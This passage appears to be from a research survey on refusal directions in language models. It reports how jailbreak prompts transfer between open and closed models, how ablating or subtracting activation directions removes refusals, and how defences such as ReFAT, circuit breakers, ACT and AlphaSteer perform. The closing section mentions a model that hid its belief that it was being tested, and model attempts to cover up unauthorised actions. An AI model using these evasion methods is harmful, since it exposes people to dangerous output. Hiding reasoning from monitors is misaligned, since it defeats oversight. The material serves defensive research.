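Vectors can transfer if someone first works out how one model's activations correspond to another's. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* mapped refusal directions between models in three pairs and removed the mapped direction from the target. This had much the same effect as removing the target's own direction. When the direction was mapped from Mamba to Mistral, 60% of attacks succeeded, compared with 27% for a random direction. The method still requires write access to the target.

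### What predicts transfer

Prompts might transfer because models share a weakness in how they represent refusal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested this with GCG suffixes on four small or older models. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

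For each combination, they measured how far the suffix pushed the activation away from refusal:

push = r · a(request) − r · a(request + suffix)

Here r is the refusal direction and a is the activation at the end of the instruction. In a regression using only push, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 on Llama 2 7B, with the other two models in between. When the researchers added other measures, push remained the strongest predictor on three models. On Vicuna 13B, the request's initial position along the refusal direction was a stronger predictor. Similarity between the original request and the new one was a weak predictor.

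Most of this evidence concerns new requests to the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 3B. A larger push was also associated with success when suffixes from Llama were used on Qwen, but suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama too rarely for a meaningful analysis. The evidence linking refusal directions to transfer between models therefore comes only from transfer from Llama to Qwen.

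Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, covered far more models. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each resulting prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. They measured how similar two models were by checking, over 10,000 harmless prompts, how often prompts with activations close together in one model also had activations close together in the other.

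The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, though it was also good for some dissimilar pairs. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. This result is a correlation, and the prompts came from a fixed collection rather than a search guided by activations. An attacker can't calculate the similarity for a closed model, because that requires the model's activations.

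### Transfer between open-weight models

For each model, Akar also built one suffix meant to work on many requests, then tested that suffix on related models. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer, according to the HarmBench classifier. Each figure covers 22 requests, so one request changes it by 4.5 percentage points.

| Suffix built on | Its training requests | New requests | Training requests on other models |
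|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 45.5% | 59.1% | Qwen2.5 1.5B: 31.8%; Qwen3 4B: 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.5% | 31.8% | Gemma 1.1 2B: 9.1%; Gemma 2 9B: 0.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.4% | 36.4% | Llama 3.2 1B: 4.5% |

The right comparison for the last column is the first column of results, since both use the training requests. The Qwen suffix fell from ten successes to seven on one model and two on the other. Those two successes may not be due to the suffix, because without any attack, the four main models in the thesis, including Qwen3 4B, gave harmful answers to between 4.5% and 13.6% of the same kind of requests.

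With a different set of 20 training requests, the Qwen suffix did better, succeeding on 40% with Qwen2.5 1.5B and 25% with Qwen3 4B. The Gemma and Llama suffixes still reached no more than 10% on other models. Akar concludes that refusal suffixes transfer poorly, but the Qwen results depend a lot on the choice of training requests.

The probe-guided version of AutoDAN by Collu and colleagues did better. It starts from a handwritten jailbreak template, and its targets include Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from 2026. They tested 100 requests and used probes at several layers, so the last column gives a range.

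| Source and target | Template alone | AutoDAN | Probe-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 34% | 17–49% |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 7–30% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B to Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 61% | 41–81% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B to Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 15% | 10–38% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B to Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 66% | 32–74% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B to Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 27% | 4–50% |

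In every row, the best probes beat AutoDAN and the worst did worse than it. An attacker would have to know which probe to use, and could not choose by accuracy because accuracy hardly varied between layers.

It's also unclear why the prompts built on the two smaller models transferred as well as they did. Collu and colleagues reversed the search on those models, so that it preferred prompts the probe expected the model to refuse, and it still succeeded on 89% to 99% of requests. The probe's guidance evidently contributed little to success on those models. The researchers didn't test whether prompts from the reversed search transferred equally well, which would have shown whether the probe's readings mattered for transfer.

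### Transfer to closed models

Huang and colleagues provide the most extensive evidence on closed models. They built prompts on Llama 3 8B and sent them unchanged to other companies' models. Their attack, IRIS, searches for a prompt that makes a compliant answer likely and keeps activations small along the refusal direction. They got the compliant answer by steering Llama and recording its output, so the attack uses write access to Llama's activations but only text access to the target.

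The table compares IRIS with AutoDAN, which doesn't read activations, and with the SCAV prompt search, which does. It gives each method's success rate on 50 new AdvBench requests, using the same prompt for all 50.

| Target | AutoDAN | SCAV | IRIS with AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 14% | 54% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 70% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 60% | 76% |
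| o3-mini | 28% | 40% | 66% |

This is strong evidence that an attacker with full access to one small model could get harmful answers from closed models of that period. On HarmBench, with a different classifier, IRIS still succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o and 26% of requests to GPT-4.

The case for reading activations is weaker. AutoDAN succeeded on more than half the requests to three of the five models without reading activations. SCAV added 40 percentage points on GPT-4 but only four on GPT-4o, or two requests out of 50, and nothing on GPT-3.5 Turbo. IRIS improved on AutoDAN more consistently, but it also used text from a steered model. When an attacker could try 50 prompts per request, SCAV did slightly better than IRIS on GPT-4o (92% against 86%).

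Much of the success probably comes from the handwritten template that all three methods start from. IRIS reached only 22% on GPT-4o when combined with GCG, which doesn't use such a template, compared with 2% for ordinary GCG.

A test on newer closed models found little transfer, but it used a different attack for a different purpose. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Researchers built GCG suffixes on Qwen3 4B and kept those that worked on it. These suffixes succeeded at best about 25% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, falling to around 22% on a large reasoning model. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

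The low figures don't show that newer models have fixed the weakness that Huang and colleagues exploited. Ordinary GCG barely worked on GPT-4o either, so the figures may reflect the attack more than the models. These closed models also date from 2025, and their successors would need new tests.

Mura and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether LatentBreak's prompts transfer to other models. The prompts don't depend on a nonsense suffix that suits only one model. But each search stops as soon as the target model gives a harmful answer, and the activations of successful prompts have often moved only slightly, so a different model might still refuse. A useful experiment would send the original requests and the prompts from LatentBreak and LogitBreak to the same closed model. Since only LatentBreak reads activations, the comparison would show whether reading them helps against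 a model that the attacker can't see inside.

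## Which defences hold against which attacker

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen prompts before the model reads them, run probes on the activations, steer the model towards refusing, and check replies before sending them. A customer who sends prompts can't turn these safeguards off. But they are separate software, so somebody who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The only protection left is whatever training has built into the weights, and the downloader can try to remove that too.

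| Attacker | Filters, probes and protective steering | Changes made in training |
|---|---|---|
| Customer who only sends prompts | Stay on | Stay in place |
| Someone who develops a prompt on a local copy and sends it to a company | Missing from the local copy, on at the company | Usually the same in both copies |
| Supplier of a tampered steering vector | The operator's text filters stay on, but the vector can change what probes read | Stay in the weights, but the vector can cancel their effect |
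| Someone who runs the weights | Can leave them out | Can try to ablate them or fine-tune them away |

A perplexity filter stopped nearly all the suffix attacks in the LatentBreak tests, but it does not stop someone who ablates the refusal direction in their own copy of the model and then asks in plain words. Defending an open-weight model depends on how well the changes made in training survive such edits.

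### Training a model to refuse without the refusal direction

The most direct answer to ablation is to ablate the direction during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, call this ReFAT. They fine-tuned models on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers. With probability p, they removed the refusal direction at every layer while the model processed a harmful request, so that it had to learn to refuse from other signs of harm. Averaged over the examples, the training minimises

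L = − p log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a direction computed at the start would soon be out of date. Yu and colleagues recomputed it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, which takes little compute because it needs only forward passes. ReFAT needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning, while R2D2, which runs a GCG search during training, needs more than 2,500 times as many.

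They then attacked three models with 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three harm classifiers. Each cell below shows GCG's success rate, followed by ablation's. Continuous adversarial training, one of the methods they compared, uses gradients to find changes to the input embeddings that make a model comply, then trains the model to refuse despite those changes.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Continuous adversarial training | ReFAT |
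|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.1% / 53.3% | 28.3% / 50.8% | 11.8% / 36.5% | 13.3% / 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.5% / 85.6% | 57.5% / 70.0% | 19.9% / 67.2% | 16.6% / 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 61.4% / 92.8% | 54.7% / 44.2% | 14.9% / 64.4% | 11.6% / 18.8% |

Continuous adversarial training did about as well as ReFAT against GCG, but ablation still succeeded against it on about two thirds of requests to Mistral and Gemma. Only ReFAT greatly reduced the success of both attacks on all three models, and it changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points. The test somewhat favours ReFAT because the ablation attack was nearly the same as the intervention used to train it.

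Yu and colleagues argue that training against ablation also protects a model from prompt attacks because those attacks work by suppressing the same refusal direction. They took successful prompts from four kinds of attack and measured how each attack moved the average activation. The movement pointed away from refusal far more than chance would explain. When they reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks stopped working.

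The reset is weaker evidence than it looks because adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, as Arditi and colleagues found. Restoring a high value would therefore probably block a prompt attack regardless of how the attack worked. The fall in this value is better evidence, but it shows only that suppression accompanies successful attacks.

ReFAT doesn't remove harmful knowledge. Some GCG prompts still got harmful answers from the trained Llama model, often by making it answer in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied language, because their harmless examples were unlike these prompts. The tests also covered only one difference-in-means direction. An attacker with the weights could ablate a cone of directions or fine-tune the model to comply, and the tests don't show whether ReFAT would slow either attack.

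### Varied openings and stable rank

One reason why a single direction is so effective may be that refusals in training data start with the same few words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a study from August, traces the effect through the gradients. Suppose that the refusal to a request begins with the token r. At the last layer, the gradient for this token is

g = Wp − w_r

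where w_r is the vector that the output layer uses for token r, and Wp is the average of all such vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. Training moves activations roughly against the gradient, and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with "I", every harmful request gets a push in the same direction. Different openings spread the pushes out.

Labunets measures the spread with stable rank. Take a matrix M with one row per harmful request, each row being the request's activation minus the harmless average. Then

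stable rank of M = (total squared length of the rows) / (largest squared length along any single direction)

If all the rows lie on one line, the stable rank is 1. If they divide equally among k perpendicular directions, it is k.

In the two-dimensional example, the harmless average is (1, 1). Two harmful requests at (4, 5) both differ from it by (3, 4), so the stable rank is 1, and ablating the difference in means removes the whole difference for both. Now suppose the two requests are at (5, 1) and (1, 3). They differ from the average by (4, 0) and (0, 2), with squared lengths of 16 and 4, so the stable rank is 20/16 = 1.25. The difference in means is (2, 1). Ablating it leaves each request with a difference of length 1.79, which is 45% of the original for the first and 89% for the second. A later layer could still use that remainder to trigger a refusal.

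In the training data, the matrix that records the refusals' opening tokens has a stable rank of exactly 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if all the refusals start with the same token and 16 if they divide equally among 16 opening tokens. The activations vary much less, with a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 for the ordinary refusals of OLMo 2 1B, the small open-weight model that Labunets studied.

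To test whether variety helps, Labunets trained copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 openings. Training stopped once a copy refused about 60% of the questions, so all the copies started from a similar refusal rate. More openings gave a higher stable rank, and ablation then removed fewer refusals. A separate comparison of harmful prompts, with no new training, showed the same pattern, but the effect on refusals was slight.

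This supports the explanation better than it supports the defence. The model is small, the questions in the training experiment were harmless, and Labunets left out attacks that ablate several directions, which are the obvious response to a spread-out refusal signal. Labunets also thinks variety alone is unlikely to be a complete defence. The defence changes only how the model declines, so anyone who removes the refusals gets whatever answer the model could already give.

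Developers could also train on longer refusals that discuss the request and give reasons for declining it, which might tie refusal to more of the model's knowledge about harm. But length alone wouldn't remove the concentration Labunets describes, because a long refusal can still start with "I".

### Safety measures in pretraining

The defences so far add or rearrange refusals in a model that has already read harmful material. Developers can also act earlier, by changing the text from which the model learns. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested this in October 2025 on versions of SmolLM2, an open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters. The versions differed in which safety measures their training had included:

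- Filtering kept only text that a classifier rated safe.
- Rephrasing turned unsafe passages into educational or cautionary ones.
- Metatags labelled text as harmful or safe.
- Refusal dialogues showed the model declining requests.

The researchers gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after ablation, and had a ChatGPT model judge whether each reply was a refusal. The version with filtering and rephrasing refused the most harmful prompts before ablation but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding metatags made the loss small, and the version with all four measures lost the fewest refusals.

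The paper's conclusion that refusal training alone is fragile is harder to check, because every SmolLM2 version with refusal dialogues also had filtering and rephrasing. The results section also reports that adding the dialogues reduced the effect of ablation.

The attack may also have been weak. As the paper describes it, the researchers subtracted each group's average from the harmful and harmless activations, then took the direction along which the combined set varied most. Subtracting the averages removes the difference between them, which is the refusal direction in most other work, and leaves only variation within the groups, such as differences of topic. The edit removed many refusals from some models, so its direction must have had some connection with refusal. But it removed none from Qwen3, although other researchers have steered Qwen3 8B successfully with a difference in means.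 A model that kept refusing after this edit might therefore stop refusing after a better one.

Filtering is the only measure in this section that could keep harmful knowledge out of a model, but counting refusals can't show whether it did. If a filtered model stops refusing but gives a vague or wrong answer because it never learned the facts, the filter has worked, yet the answer is counted as a failure. The right test would check whether the ablated model's answers contain correct and dangerous information. It would also need a larger model, since one with 1.7 billion parameters may know little of use to an attacker even without filtering.

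### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers target the internal states in which a model would produce harmful text, whatever the prompt. The training runs the model on harmful material and changes the weights until its activations on that material are perpendicular to the original ones. The model then can't continue as it would have before, and its reply breaks off or becomes a refusal.

In *AlphaSteer*, Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared circuit breakers with their own method on seven kinds of prompt attack. Circuit breakers raised the average share of attacks that failed from 21% to 87% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 25% to 70% on Gemma 2 9B. They also lowered Qwen's score in grade-school mathematics from 96% to 17%, but Gemma's only from 79% to 73%. A gap that large suggests that the training settings suited one model better than the other, so Qwen's drop may overstate how much circuit breakers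 have to reduce a model's performance.

The harmful knowledge is still in the model, and LatentBreak's successes against two models with circuit breakers show that prompts can sometimes reach it. These were all prompt attacks, so they provide little evidence about what someone could do by changing activations. Removing the refusal direction wouldn't necessarily disable a circuit breaker, because a circuit breaker doesn't rely on the model deciding to refuse. But the training shifts activations, and someone with the weights could try to find the direction of that shift and reverse it. An experiment with a newer defence shows that this can work.

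### A defence that stops prompts but not subtraction

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, start from the observation that a disguised harmful request gets an answer because the model represents it differently from the plain version. Activation Consistency Training (ACT) removes the difference. Each training example pairs a plain request with a disguised one. The two prompts end with the same few template tokens, about six, just before the reply. At those tokens and at every layer, training minimises

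L = sum of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in an unchanged copy. A similar term for harmless prompts keeps their activations close to the original. The method needs no example answers. Shah and colleagues used only about 100 pairs per model, plus 100 harmless instructions.

One study compared ACT with a version that trains on outputs, teaching the model to answer the disguised request as it would answer the plain one. It tested both on five open-weight reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4, Phi-4 and gpt-oss families. The hardest test used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model, so that the attacker could adapt to the defence. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on nearly every request. Against ACT, its success rate fell to near zero on three of the five models.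 Training on outputs helped much less reliably.

The ACT model also refused when Shah and colleagues replaced its chain of thought with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply. The model trained on outputs often complied after the same change. This suggests that the ACT model's refusal is determined before its reasoning starts. Replacing the reasoning had more effect on the DeepSeek model that Yang and colleagues tested.

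They then looked at what ACT had changed. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the trained and original models' activations at the template tokens, and scaled the result to length one:

d = average of (h_ACT − h_original), scaled to length one

On Qwen3 8B, adding d to the original model and subtracting it from the ACT model changed little at a strength of 1. At a strength of 10, the two models had almost swapped behaviour, with the original refusing nearly all the jailbreak prompts and the ACT model complying with most of them. Adding d hardly affected the original model's responses to harmless prompts up to a strength of 5, but at the highest strength the model refused about 21% of these prompts.

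In the two-dimensional example, suppose a plain request has the activation (5, 5) and a disguised version has (2, 1). The model refuses when the two numbers add up to more than 6, so it refuses only the plain request. ACT trains the model to shift the disguised version's activation by (3, 4), to (5, 5), so that the model refuses it too. An attacker who can only write prompts then has to find a disguise to which the shift doesn't apply, but an attacker who can change activations can subtract (3, 4) to return to (2, 1), where the model doesn't refuse.

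A defence can be very strong against prompt attacks and add almost no protection against steering. Mishra and colleagues saw the same pattern with latent adversarial training. ReFAT shows that protection against ablation can carry over to prompt attacks, at least when training includes ablation.

However, subtracting d isn't a practical attack in this form. Computing d requires a copy of the original model, and anyone who has that copy has no need to attack the defended one. The experiment shows that a removable direction exists. An attacker with only the ACT model would need another way to find it, perhaps a difference in means, and might do worse.

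Even among prompt attackers, which defence works better can depend on whether the attacker adapts. Shah and colleagues also tested ACT and training on outputs against prompt injection. On gpt-oss-20B, a fixed set of injections succeeded 29.6% of the time against ACT and 4.4% against training on outputs. Adaptive attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time against ACT and 57.4% against training on outputs. Shah and colleagues warn that attackers with gradients may also get past ACT, and they don't know how well it survives further fine-tuning.

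Whichever defence is built into a model's weights, someone who downloads the model and finds ablation blocked can still fine-tune it. A defence against ablation alone might make refusals harder to remove, but it wouldn't make an open-weight release safe.

### AlphaSteer

Protective steering that runs on a company's servers doesn't have to withstand ablation, because customers can't switch it off. Its main problem is mistaken refusals. The conditional system by Lee and colleagues is meant to avoid them by adding a refusal vector only when a prompt looks harmful. But when Sheng and colleagues tested it on three models, it misclassified mathematics problems as malicious requests, and all three models scored zero on them.

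AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector and the separate test with one matrix Δ:

h′ = h + λΔh

The steering vector Δh now depends on the activation. Sheng and colleagues choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones. They get the first property from a projection matrix P, which keeps only the directions in which harmless activations hardly vary, so Ph is close to zero for any harmless activation. They set Δ = AP, which makes Δh close to zero for these activations too. They then fit A by least squares so that APh is as close as possible to r on examples of harmful prompts.

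For a two-dimensional case, suppose that all harmless prompts have activations with two equal numbers, like (1, 1). The rule

Δ(a, b) = (b − a) × (3, 4)

gives zero for every one of them. The average harmful request at (4, 5) gets the full refusal vector, (3, 4). A harmful request at (5, 5) gets nothing, because its activation lies where the harmless ones do.

The table shows the share of attack prompts that failed, averaged over the seven attacks, followed by a utility score that combines results on mathematics, instruction following and harmless questions that sound dangerous.

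| Model | No defence | Refusal vector on every prompt | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% / 67.1 | 100% / 29.1 | 92% / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% / 77.6 | 100% / 19.7 | 97% / 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% / 63.8 | 99% / 2.4 | 98% / 62.4 |

Without changing the weights, AlphaSteer protected models nearly as well as the fixed vector did, with almost no loss of usefulness. Its weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of requests written in cipher still succeeded. Sheng and colleagues don't know whether it works on larger models or on reasoning models.

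### Comparing the runtime defences

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) is an independent comparison of no defence, a fixed refusal vector, conditional steering, AlphaSteer, and steering that a probe switches on. It covers seven models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and five types of attack. In November, Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave all the empirical results unsupported. So we can't use the paper to judge which of these defences works best, and the evidence for AlphaSteer's good results still comes from its own developers' tests.

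Mitra stands by one theoretical argument. Some defences act only when an activation differs enough from a harmless reference, so they stay off if an attack produces an activation that matches the reference, as AlphaSteer does at (5, 5) in the example. This is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show how often a real prompt could match the reference and still get a harmful answer. Mitra's evidence on that point came from the faulty experiments. The search by Winninger and colleagues is more informative, because it had to target more than one layer before any attack worked. A defence that reads several layers should be harder to get past than one that reads only one.

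The paper also proposes reading the activations of the reply as well as the prompt. The clearest reason to do this is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. Some services allow prefilling for harmless purposes, such as fixing the format of a reply. An agreeable opening may make the activations at the end of the prompt look harmless. Once the model starts to write, its activations also reflect what it is about to say. A response probe averages the activations over the first few generated tokens, estimates whether the reply is becoming harmful, and stops it if so.

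The idea is reasonable, but the same correction applies to Mitra's figures for it. A new test should use attack prompts unlike the probe's training examples, and count how many harmful replies the probe stops in time and how many harmless ones it interrupts.

### Monitors at Anthropic

Anthropic already uses activation-based monitors. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability researchers had turned from trying to explain models completely to work that could help safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought. A monitor that reads only text could miss what such a model is doing, so reading activations directly is more urgent.

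One of the tools turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The more accurate the rebuilt activation, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

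According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Attackers can sometimes evade monitors that read activations.

Lindsey's main concern is misconduct by the model itself, such as attempts to cover up actions it wasn't allowed to take. A monitor that catches this well may be better or worse at catching a user's disguised request, so a company would have to test the two separately.
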